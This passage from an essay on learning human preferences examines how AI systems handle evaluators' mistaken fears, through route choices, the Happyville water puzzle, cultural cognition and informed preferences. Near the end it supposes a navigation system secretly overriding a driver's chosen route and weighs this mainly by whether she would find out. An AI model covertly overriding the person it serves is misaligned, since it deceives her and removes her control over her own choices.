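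Even unlimited simulations may not help if evaluators only compare outcomes, because a comparison records which trip was better but not by how much. Suppose the accident risk is 1 per cent and an accident is so serious that the driver loses 10,000 minutes. The detour is then better by 94 minutes on average. But in 99 out of 100 pairs of simulated trips, the evaluator sees a 10-minute trip and a 16-minute trip, and with the same sensitivity as before she prefers the shorter one 65 per cent of the time. In the remaining pair she almost always prefers the detour. Overall the shortcut wins 64 per cent of the comparisons, so a reward model that scores routes will rate it about 6 minutes better than the detour. The result would be the same if the accident were a hundred times worse. A reward model that scored the outcomes themselves could learn that accidents are terrible, but it would also need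 a separate estimate of how often they happen.

Some harms also come too late. Liang and colleagues prove that if a simulation stops after N steps, what it leaves out can change the difference between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is about 36 after 100 steps and 0.004 after 1,000. A short simulation of a diet or a drug could easily end before the most important illness appears.

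The simulator may also reproduce the evaluator's mistake. If a language model has learned that children who swim after lunch get cramps and drown, it may simulate that outcome, and the evaluator will think her fear was justified.

### Asking only how bad the outcomes are

Designers can also deal with rare harms by asking evaluators only how bad each outcome would be and taking the probabilities from records or forecasters. They would ask the driver to suppose that she has had the accident, with the scraped door and the morning of phone calls, and to say how long a delay would be equally bad. She says 100 minutes. The accident records give a risk of 1 per cent, so the shortcut counts as 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 11 minutes and the system takes it. If a guardrail removes the risk, the total falls to 10. On any other road, the system will accept a one-minute delay to avoid a 1 per cent risk of such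 an accident, which is what she wants. The calculation doesn't use the driver's belief about the bridge, so she doesn't have to change it.

Designers have to word the question carefully, because asking "How much would you give up to avoid the danger on the bridge?" invites her to multiply by 20 per cent before she answers. They also have to ask separately whether she dislikes anything about the route itself, such as the height of the bridge, or the system will ignore it. Slovic found that people care whether victims chose a risk and who benefits from it, so a list of outcomes that counts only injuries would leave out some of their values.

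The same division would help when a chatbot user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Raters can judge how useful the answer is to an honest user and how bad a poisoning would be. They can't know how many users want to poison someone, but the company may be able to estimate that from its own investigations.

People can be wrong about how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic and then asks for it during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her if she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, but her earlier choice is the better guide if she still wanted a natural birth and couldn't hold out. Designers who ask about outcomes that evaluators have never experienced face the same uncertainty, and it may help to ask people who have experienced them.

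### Who supplies the probabilities

Somebody still has to decide that the risk on the bridge is 1 per cent. Accident records give an average over all drivers and hours, but the driver may know something about her own trips. If she crosses at six on winter mornings, when frost raises the risk to 7 per cent, the shortcut amounts to 17 minutes once the risk is counted, and she is right to take the detour. Designers should therefore ask why she avoids the bridge before they replace her estimate with theirs. They don't need an exact number, though, because the shortcut is better at any risk below 6 per cent. Estimates of 0.5 and 3 per cent both favour the same route.

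Experts may also share the superstition. Suppose designers had built a system for hand surgeons when textbooks still warned against adrenaline. Patients would have told the designers that losing a finger was 1,000 times as bad as having a tourniquet, and experts would have said that adrenaline kills one finger in 100. The expected harm from adrenaline would then have been 10 times that of a tourniquet, so the system would have recommended the tourniquet, as it would have if it had learned from the surgeons' choices.

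This mistake is easy to correct because the false belief is a single labelled number, which designers can update when better evidence arrives without asking the patients again. The 3,110 safe injections that Lalonde's team reported are consistent with a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. At that risk, the expected loss from adrenaline is 1, no worse than that from a tourniquet. Better evidence therefore corrects this system, but it makes the error worse when designers infer values from surgeons' choices.

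Designers could try to find reliable experts by scoring their past forecasts, but this works only for events that someone has observed. If every surgeon obeys the rule, nobody can check a forecast about adrenaline. An expert with an excellent record on infections and healing times could still be completely wrong about adrenaline. I think designers should therefore record, next to each probability, how many times anyone has tried the feared action. An estimated risk of 1 in 100 based on no trials is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, and the system should not treat it like the same estimate based on 10,000 trials.

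### Questions that separate a belief from a value

Designers can also look for situations where a false belief and an unusual value lead to different choices. Suppose three drivers all treat the shortcut as if it took 30 minutes. The first believes the risk of an accident is 20 per cent and considers an accident as bad as losing 100 minutes. The second knows the risk is 1 per cent but would lose 2,000 minutes to avoid an accident. The third knows the risk and considers an accident as bad as the first driver does, but dislikes the bridge itself enough to spend 19 minutes avoiding it. The table shows how often each would take the shortcut in four situations.

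| Situation | False belief | Dread of accidents | Dislike of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic adds 2 minutes to the shortcut | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| A guardrail removes the risk | 65% | 65% | 21% |
| She accepts that the risk is 1% | 62% | 20% | 20% |
| She supposes that the risk is 5% | 52% | Under 0.1% | 14% |

As before, neither traffic nor the guardrail distinguishes a false belief from dread, but the guardrail identifies the driver who dislikes the bridge. Asking the driver to suppose a risk of 5 per cent distinguishes the two best. If she then chooses the shortcut even once, that favours a false belief over dread by more than 6,000 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 if she chooses it after accepting a risk of 1 per cent. The question is cheap to ask because nobody has to alter the bridge, but Manski warns that people's answers about imaginary choices may differ from what they do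 when they have more information. He suggests letting them state the probability that they would choose each option.

Computers can search for such questions automatically. In active preference learning, the system picks the comparison whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most:

information = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

If designers think a false belief and dread are equally likely, they start with one bit of uncertainty. One answer about traffic provides no information, one about a 1 per cent risk provides 0.14 bits, and one about a 5 per cent risk provides 0.33 bits.

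Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, used this approach with robots that had already learned from imperfect demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The method sorts the task's features into those the person taught well, those the person taught poorly and those that don't matter. It keeps what the robot learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second and assumes the third has almost no effect on the reward. The most informative questions are then about the poorly taught features, and the robot can tell the person which features to concentrate on.

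In simulations, this recovered 13 per cent more reward on average than standard active learning after five questions, and 11 per cent more after ten. Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task. Both the better starting point and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and people found the questions easier to answer with an explanation. But one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the highlighted feature compared with the others. In some simulations, explanations helped at first and then made the results worse, because the answers no longer showed how people balanced the highlighted feature against the rest.

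The method could miss false beliefs, which it was not designed to find. It judges how well someone taught a feature partly by how consistently she handled it, and a person with a strong fear is very consistent. If a woman always keeps a care robot's harmless scanner away from her father because she thinks it burns him, the method would probably count the scanner as well taught and ask her nothing about it. Even if the robot did ask, its model of her answers includes what she wants and pays attention to, but not what she believes, so more comparisons would only make its estimate of the wrong penalty more precise. Designers would have to add her beliefs to the unknowns and let the robot ask questions that specify the risk, such as whether she would still want the scanner off if it could not burn anyone.

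## When a mistaken fear should still count

Designers who discover that an evaluator's fear is mistaken still have to decide whether the system should respect it. *Trouble in Happyville* (Portney, 1992) presents a well-known economics puzzle about the same choice. In a town of 1,000 adults, the drinking water contains a natural contaminant. Every resident believes it may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate and would willingly pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The director of environmental protection consults the ten best risk assessors in the world, several of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. All ten find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. They can't prove that it is harmless, but they would stake their reputations on it. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all officials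 and remain frightened.

Portney asked readers how much the town would gain each year by removing the contaminant. Economists generally measure benefits by what people are willing to pay, which gives $1 million. If only the effect on health counts, the answer is zero. Portney then supposed that the contaminant came from industry, and asked whether readers who answered $1 million would make the polluter pay that much in damages every year. Many people who would let the residents spend their own money on a false fear may hesitate to make someone else pay for it.

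### Two kinds of director

The director can refuse to treat the water, treat it, or keep trying to persuade the residents. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare a populist director, who maximizes welfare according to the residents' beliefs, with a paternalistic one, who uses the director's own beliefs. The populist has an obvious reason to treat the water, but the paternalist may also treat it, because frightened people change their behaviour and the director must account for that.

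Suppose each resident's $1,000 has three parts: $400 she would save on bottled water, $200 she would pay to stop worrying, and $400 she would pay to avoid the cancer she expects from the tap water she still cooks with. The populist counts all $1,000. The paternalist ignores the imaginary cancers but counts the savings on bottled water, because that money is really being spent. Both directors should build the plant if treatment costs $300 per resident, but only the populist should if it costs $700.

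*Mad Cows, Terrorism and Junk Food* (2008) argues that people's well-being depends on both the real risk and the risk they perceive, partly because fear is itself a form of suffering. That is a reason to count the worry as well, and a paternalist who accepts it counts $600. The article also considers spending money on information. A campaign that cured the fear for $100 per resident would bring the same $600 more cheaply, but Happyville's director has already tried that.

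A fake treatment plant might be cheaper still. If the residents believed it worked, they would stop worrying and stop buying bottled water, so a calculation that counted only these benefits would favour deceiving them. It would leave out the residents' claim to be dealt with honestly and the effect on their trust if they found out.

People can also fear too little. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* reports that in many situations the best policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, if a council is deciding how much to spend on a bathing beach, timid swimmers will use it too rarely and reckless ones will use it in dangerous weather. Both get less out of the beach than well-informed swimmers would, so either mistake can be a reason to spend less on it.

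### Errors or values

Portney stipulated that the residents were wrong, but in real disputes about risk it is often less clear who is wrong. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed many public fears to mental shortcuts. People judge how common a danger is by how easily they can recall examples, for instance, so they overestimate tornadoes and underestimate diabetes. Sunstein wanted expert agencies, protected from political pressure, to weigh costs and benefits. He thought a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to their mistakes.

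Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, objected that many fears express values. In what they call cultural cognition, people tend to adopt the factual beliefs about a danger that suit their picture of a good society. For example, people who admire private enterprise and distrust government tend to think factories are safe, while those who blame industry for inequality tend to think they are dangerous. This would explain why nuclear power, gun control and climate change divide the public instead of setting the public as a whole against the experts. Kahan and colleagues concluded that experts who dismiss such fears override people's values.

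Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is a product of limited reasoning, partly because people pick up beliefs from those around them. He thought officials should not neglect people's values, but saw nothing undemocratic in ignoring their factual errors. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing these perceptions of risk, but conceded that it does not require respect for every culturally grounded belief, however wrong.

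In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan summarizes ten years of research in which the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most divided over climate change, fracking and the carrying of concealed handguns. This is evidence against hasty thinking as the cause of these disagreements. In one of the group's experiments, participants had to interpret a table of results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When the same kind of table was about gun control and crime, being good with numbers helped much more if the right answer suited their politics.

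Sunstein's account works better for dangers that have not become political. In the United States, people who know more science are more likely to agree with experts about artificial sweeteners, mobile phone radiation and the measles vaccine, whatever their cultural outlook. Most of the fears in the earlier sections, such as those about adrenaline and swimming after lunch, also seem not to have become political.

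Research on careful thinkers shows that not every false belief comes from carelessness, but false beliefs are still not values, even when people hold them because of their values. A learned reward should reflect the preferences a person would keep if she knew the facts. Suppose a gardener forbids her robot to use a certain weedkiller because she thinks it causes cancer. If she allows it once she accepts that it is safe, her objection was to the risk of cancer. If she still forbids it, she may dislike chemicals in her garden or the company that makes the weedkiller, and the robot should respect that.

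Expert agencies also have trouble keeping people's mistaken beliefs out of estimates of what they value. Agencies often infer the value of safety from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose workers want an extra £1,000 a year for a job they think kills one in 1,000 of them each year. That implies a value of £1 million for each death avoided. If the true risk is one in 10,000 and the agency assumes the workers know it, the agency will infer £10 million. The workers' false belief inflates the agency's estimate, just as the driver's fear of the bridge inflated the penalty for an accident.

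### Beliefs that serve other purposes

So far, "belief" has meant a person's honest estimate of what is true, but people also profess beliefs out of loyalty or faith. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) reports three studies with 1,843 American adults that tested whether ordinary people recognize this difference.

In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole from a charity, but believes John is innocent. Some participants read that Adam cared about the truth and would accept strong evidence of John's guilt. Others read that he wanted to be loyal and would resist such evidence. Participants who read a loyalty version of this or a similar story were more likely to say that the character "believes" rather than "thinks" the claim, that he "decided to believe" it, and that describing his belief as a percentage would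 be unnatural. The odds of these answers were 1.7 to 2.7 times as high as in the truth-seeking versions. Participants judged the characters about equally certain in both versions, so confidence alone does not explain the difference.

The second study reversed the task by having participants read about two people who agreed on a claim, such as that there is alien life on Earth. One stated it flatly and the other gave it a 98 per cent chance. Participants thought the one who gave a percentage cared more about accuracy and was more likely to change their mind if the evidence changed.

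In the third study, participants guessed which of the two people had later done something. The act was either one that made sense only if the claim was true, such as anonymously giving $1,000 for research into threats from aliens, or a public show of support, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts. Participants leaned more towards the person who had given a percentage for the anonymous gift than for the public show of support. They still thought the person who had spoken flatly was somewhat more likely to have done either, probably because that person seemed more certain.

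These studies are about how people interpret other people's beliefs, so they provide only indirect evidence that different kinds of belief exist. Vesga and colleagues also did not test rituals or taboos. But if some taboos work as Adam's loyalty does, asking people for probabilities could mislead designers badly. Suppose a fisherman dreads storms, but avoids whistling on board to show his crew that he is one of them. He would give up £5 rather than whistle, and he says that whistling brings a storm half the time. Designers who take him literally will calculate that a storm matters to him only as much as losing £10, since 0.5 × 10 = 5. A system that learned this could send him out in a gale to save £20 in harbour fees.

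His other choices would help reveal this. If he really expected a storm after a passenger whistled, he would tie down the cargo. If he only frowns at the passenger, his stated belief is a poor estimate of the probability he acts on.

### Four reasons to keep away

Whether a system should respect a person's caution depends on the reason for it. Sometimes information would remove the fear. The woman who keeps a care robot's infrared scanner away from her father wants only to protect him from burns. If a technician convinced her that the scanner was harmless, she would want the robot to use it, so a permanent penalty for scanning would work against what she wants.

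Some fears remain after people learn the facts. A man may know that lifts are safe and still spend every ride in terror. That terror is bad for him whatever the chance of an accident, so a system that plans his day should take it into account. But the system should not record his fear as a belief that lifts are dangerous, because it might then advise his employer against installing one.

People also keep customs whose original explanation they no longer believe. Families in several traditions cover the mirrors after a death. Some people once did this because they feared spirits, but many who do it now simply want to mourn as their parents did. A household robot that uncovered the mirrors because there are no spirits would be wrong about what the family wants. A fixed penalty for uncovering them, regardless of the real risk, would accurately represent the family's preferences, although the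 same kind of penalty was a mistake for the driver and her bridge.

Finally, the caution may be justified even though nobody can explain it. Bitter cassava, a staple root in the tropics, releases cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave it for days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste but can leave enough poison to cause illness years later. A cook who skipped the wait would notice nothing wrong, and a few months of data from a kitchen robot wouldn't show the harm either. If the robot's reward model treated the wait as a superstition, the robot could learn to skip it and eventually poison the family.

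Designers can keep a rule without believing that it is probably right. If skipping a step saves 1 unit of effort, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the step prevents a harm of 100 units, skipping it adds 2 units of expected harm, for an average net loss of 1 unit. But this argument could justify any taboo if designers imagined a terrible enough harm, so they need evidence for the 2 per cent. A rule's age is weak evidence, because the rule against injecting adrenaline into fingers also lasted for decades. Better evidence comes from what happens to people who don't follow the rule. Surgeons who injected adrenaline into fingers found almost no harm, whereas communities that adopted cassava without the full processing method have suffered cyanide poisoning.

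Experts may also agree less than they do in Happyville. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil and colleagues, surveyed toxicologists and the public, and found that the toxicologists disagreed sharply over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people. The survey suggests that the limits of the science may contribute to disputes about chemicals as much as public misconceptions do. A designer who replaces a resident's belief with a single expert's figure may therefore still be relying on a guess.

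### What people would want if they knew the facts

A natural way to handle these cases is to satisfy people's informed preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. On this view, the robot should scan the father and leave the mirrors covered. The view also gives the system a way to combine the right probabilities with the person's own values.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, shows why a system must know the reasons for a person's wants before it can do this. The paper uses "value" for anything a person wants, including things wanted only as a means. For example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. A method that simply records vaccination as rewarding cannot work out that she would lose interest if the vaccine stopped working. De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the total value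 of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values outcome o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of each further outcome x, according to her beliefs.

The paper ends with a smoker who falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health, and who would not smoke if he knew better. Suppose he gets 10 units of pleasure from smoking, counts a serious illness as a loss of 1,000, and thinks smoking raises his chance of serious illness by 0.1 percentage points. By the formula, smoking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to him. If smoking actually raises the chance by 20 percentage points, the correct figure is 10 − 200 = −190. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help him smoke, and leaves the question open.

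On the informed-preference view, a smoker's desire to smoke should not count if he would not want to smoke knowing the risk. But designers rarely know that much about a person. Steinhardt and Evans's smoker, Bob, would carry on even if a cure for the habit existed. Designers can often easily tell that someone would give up her plan if she knew the facts, but it is much harder to tell what she would choose instead.

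Learning the facts may also change what a person values. If a belief about factories is part of someone's political identity, she might have to become a rather different person to give it up, and we could no longer infer what she would want from her present values. Designers could avoid guessing by giving people the facts and letting them choose, but some people will not accept the facts.

Even a correct account of someone's informed preferences can be a poor guide to how to treat her now. The driver would happily take the shortcut if she knew the true risk, but if the car takes it while she still thinks the risk is 20 per cent, she will be terrified. Some philosophers therefore ask what an informed version of her would want for her while she still holds the false belief. That version might well choose the detour until someone had persuaded the driver of the true risk.

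Another objection is that people are entitled to make some of their own mistakes. If we let people decide only because they usually know what is good for them, a false belief weakens the case for letting them. But making decisions may also be valuable in itself, even when they rest on false beliefs. The law already makes some freedoms depend on knowledge. As *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) notes, a driving licence protects other people from drivers who don't know the rules, while limits on who can buy complex investments protect the buyers themselves. These rules stop uninformed people from taking risks, so they give little support for forcing someone to take a risk she wrongly thinks is too high.

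### Comply, inform, ask or override

A navigation system with access to the accident records could route the driver around the bridge she fears, tell her the true risk, ask why she avoids the bridge, or choose a route based on the true risk without consulting her. The table shows how bad each road would actually be for her, measured in minutes, in four situations. It assumes that a frightening crossing, or giving up a family custom, would be as bad for her as losing 8 minutes.

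| Why she avoids the bridge | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| She overestimates the risk, and the facts would reassure her | 16 | 11 |
| Crossing frightens her even when she knows the risk | 16 | 19 |
| The detour passes a shrine where her family always stops | 16 | 19 |
| Frost, missing from the designers' records, raises the risk to 7% | 16 | 17 |

A system that replaces her belief with the official 1 per cent will count the shortcut as 11 minutes in every row and be wrong in three of them. Even in the first row, 11 minutes is right only once she has accepted the facts.

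Complying is safe in this example, but if the facts would reassure her, she loses 5 minutes every morning, or about 21 hours over 250 working days. A patient who refuses a useful scan because of a false fear could lose much more.

Telling someone the risk costs almost nothing, but people do not always believe or act on what they hear, and it matters who tells them. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) had people read invented news stories about a hazard. Readers rated the risk higher when the story described an angry, distrustful public meeting, even though the risk information was the same. A company that wants people to believe its safety figures may therefore do better to have someone independent publish them.

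Asking her takes a little time but can distinguish all four situations. The system could ask whether she would still prefer the detour if the risk were only 1 per cent. If she says no, it can show her the accident records and ask whether she knows of anything they leave out, such as frost. If she says yes, it can ask whether the bridge frightens her or the detour matters to her. A fear may also fade with practice. If her distress on the first crossing is as bad for her as 8 minutes of extra travel, and halves each time, three crossings cause distress equivalent to 14 minutes and save 15 minutes of travel. She might want to try that, but the choice should be hers.

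Overriding her without telling her also risks her trust. Suppose the system saves her 10 minutes a day on other trips and could save 5 more by taking the bridge. If the chance that she would find out and stop using the system is more than one in three, the secret shortcut loses time on average. Governments have faced the same problem. *Risk Perception, Communication, and Community Relations* blames the stalemate over a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada on officials' disregard for local feeling. Public distrust came to outweigh anything the experts said about safety.

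The case for acting on corrected beliefs is much stronger when the evaluator is not the person the system serves. A surgeon's false belief about adrenaline is no reason for her patient to endure a tourniquet, and a chatbot rater's fear of swimming after lunch is no reason for a stranger's child to stay out of the water. As in Portney's example of the polluter, someone else would bear the burden of the fear. The patient and the child's mother may have fears of their own, and the system should ask them about those.

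A system can also act on a fear without learning it as a value. It can take the detour and record that the driver asked for it because she thinks the bridge is dangerous. If the council later installs a guardrail, the system can tell her and ask whether she wants to try the shortcut.
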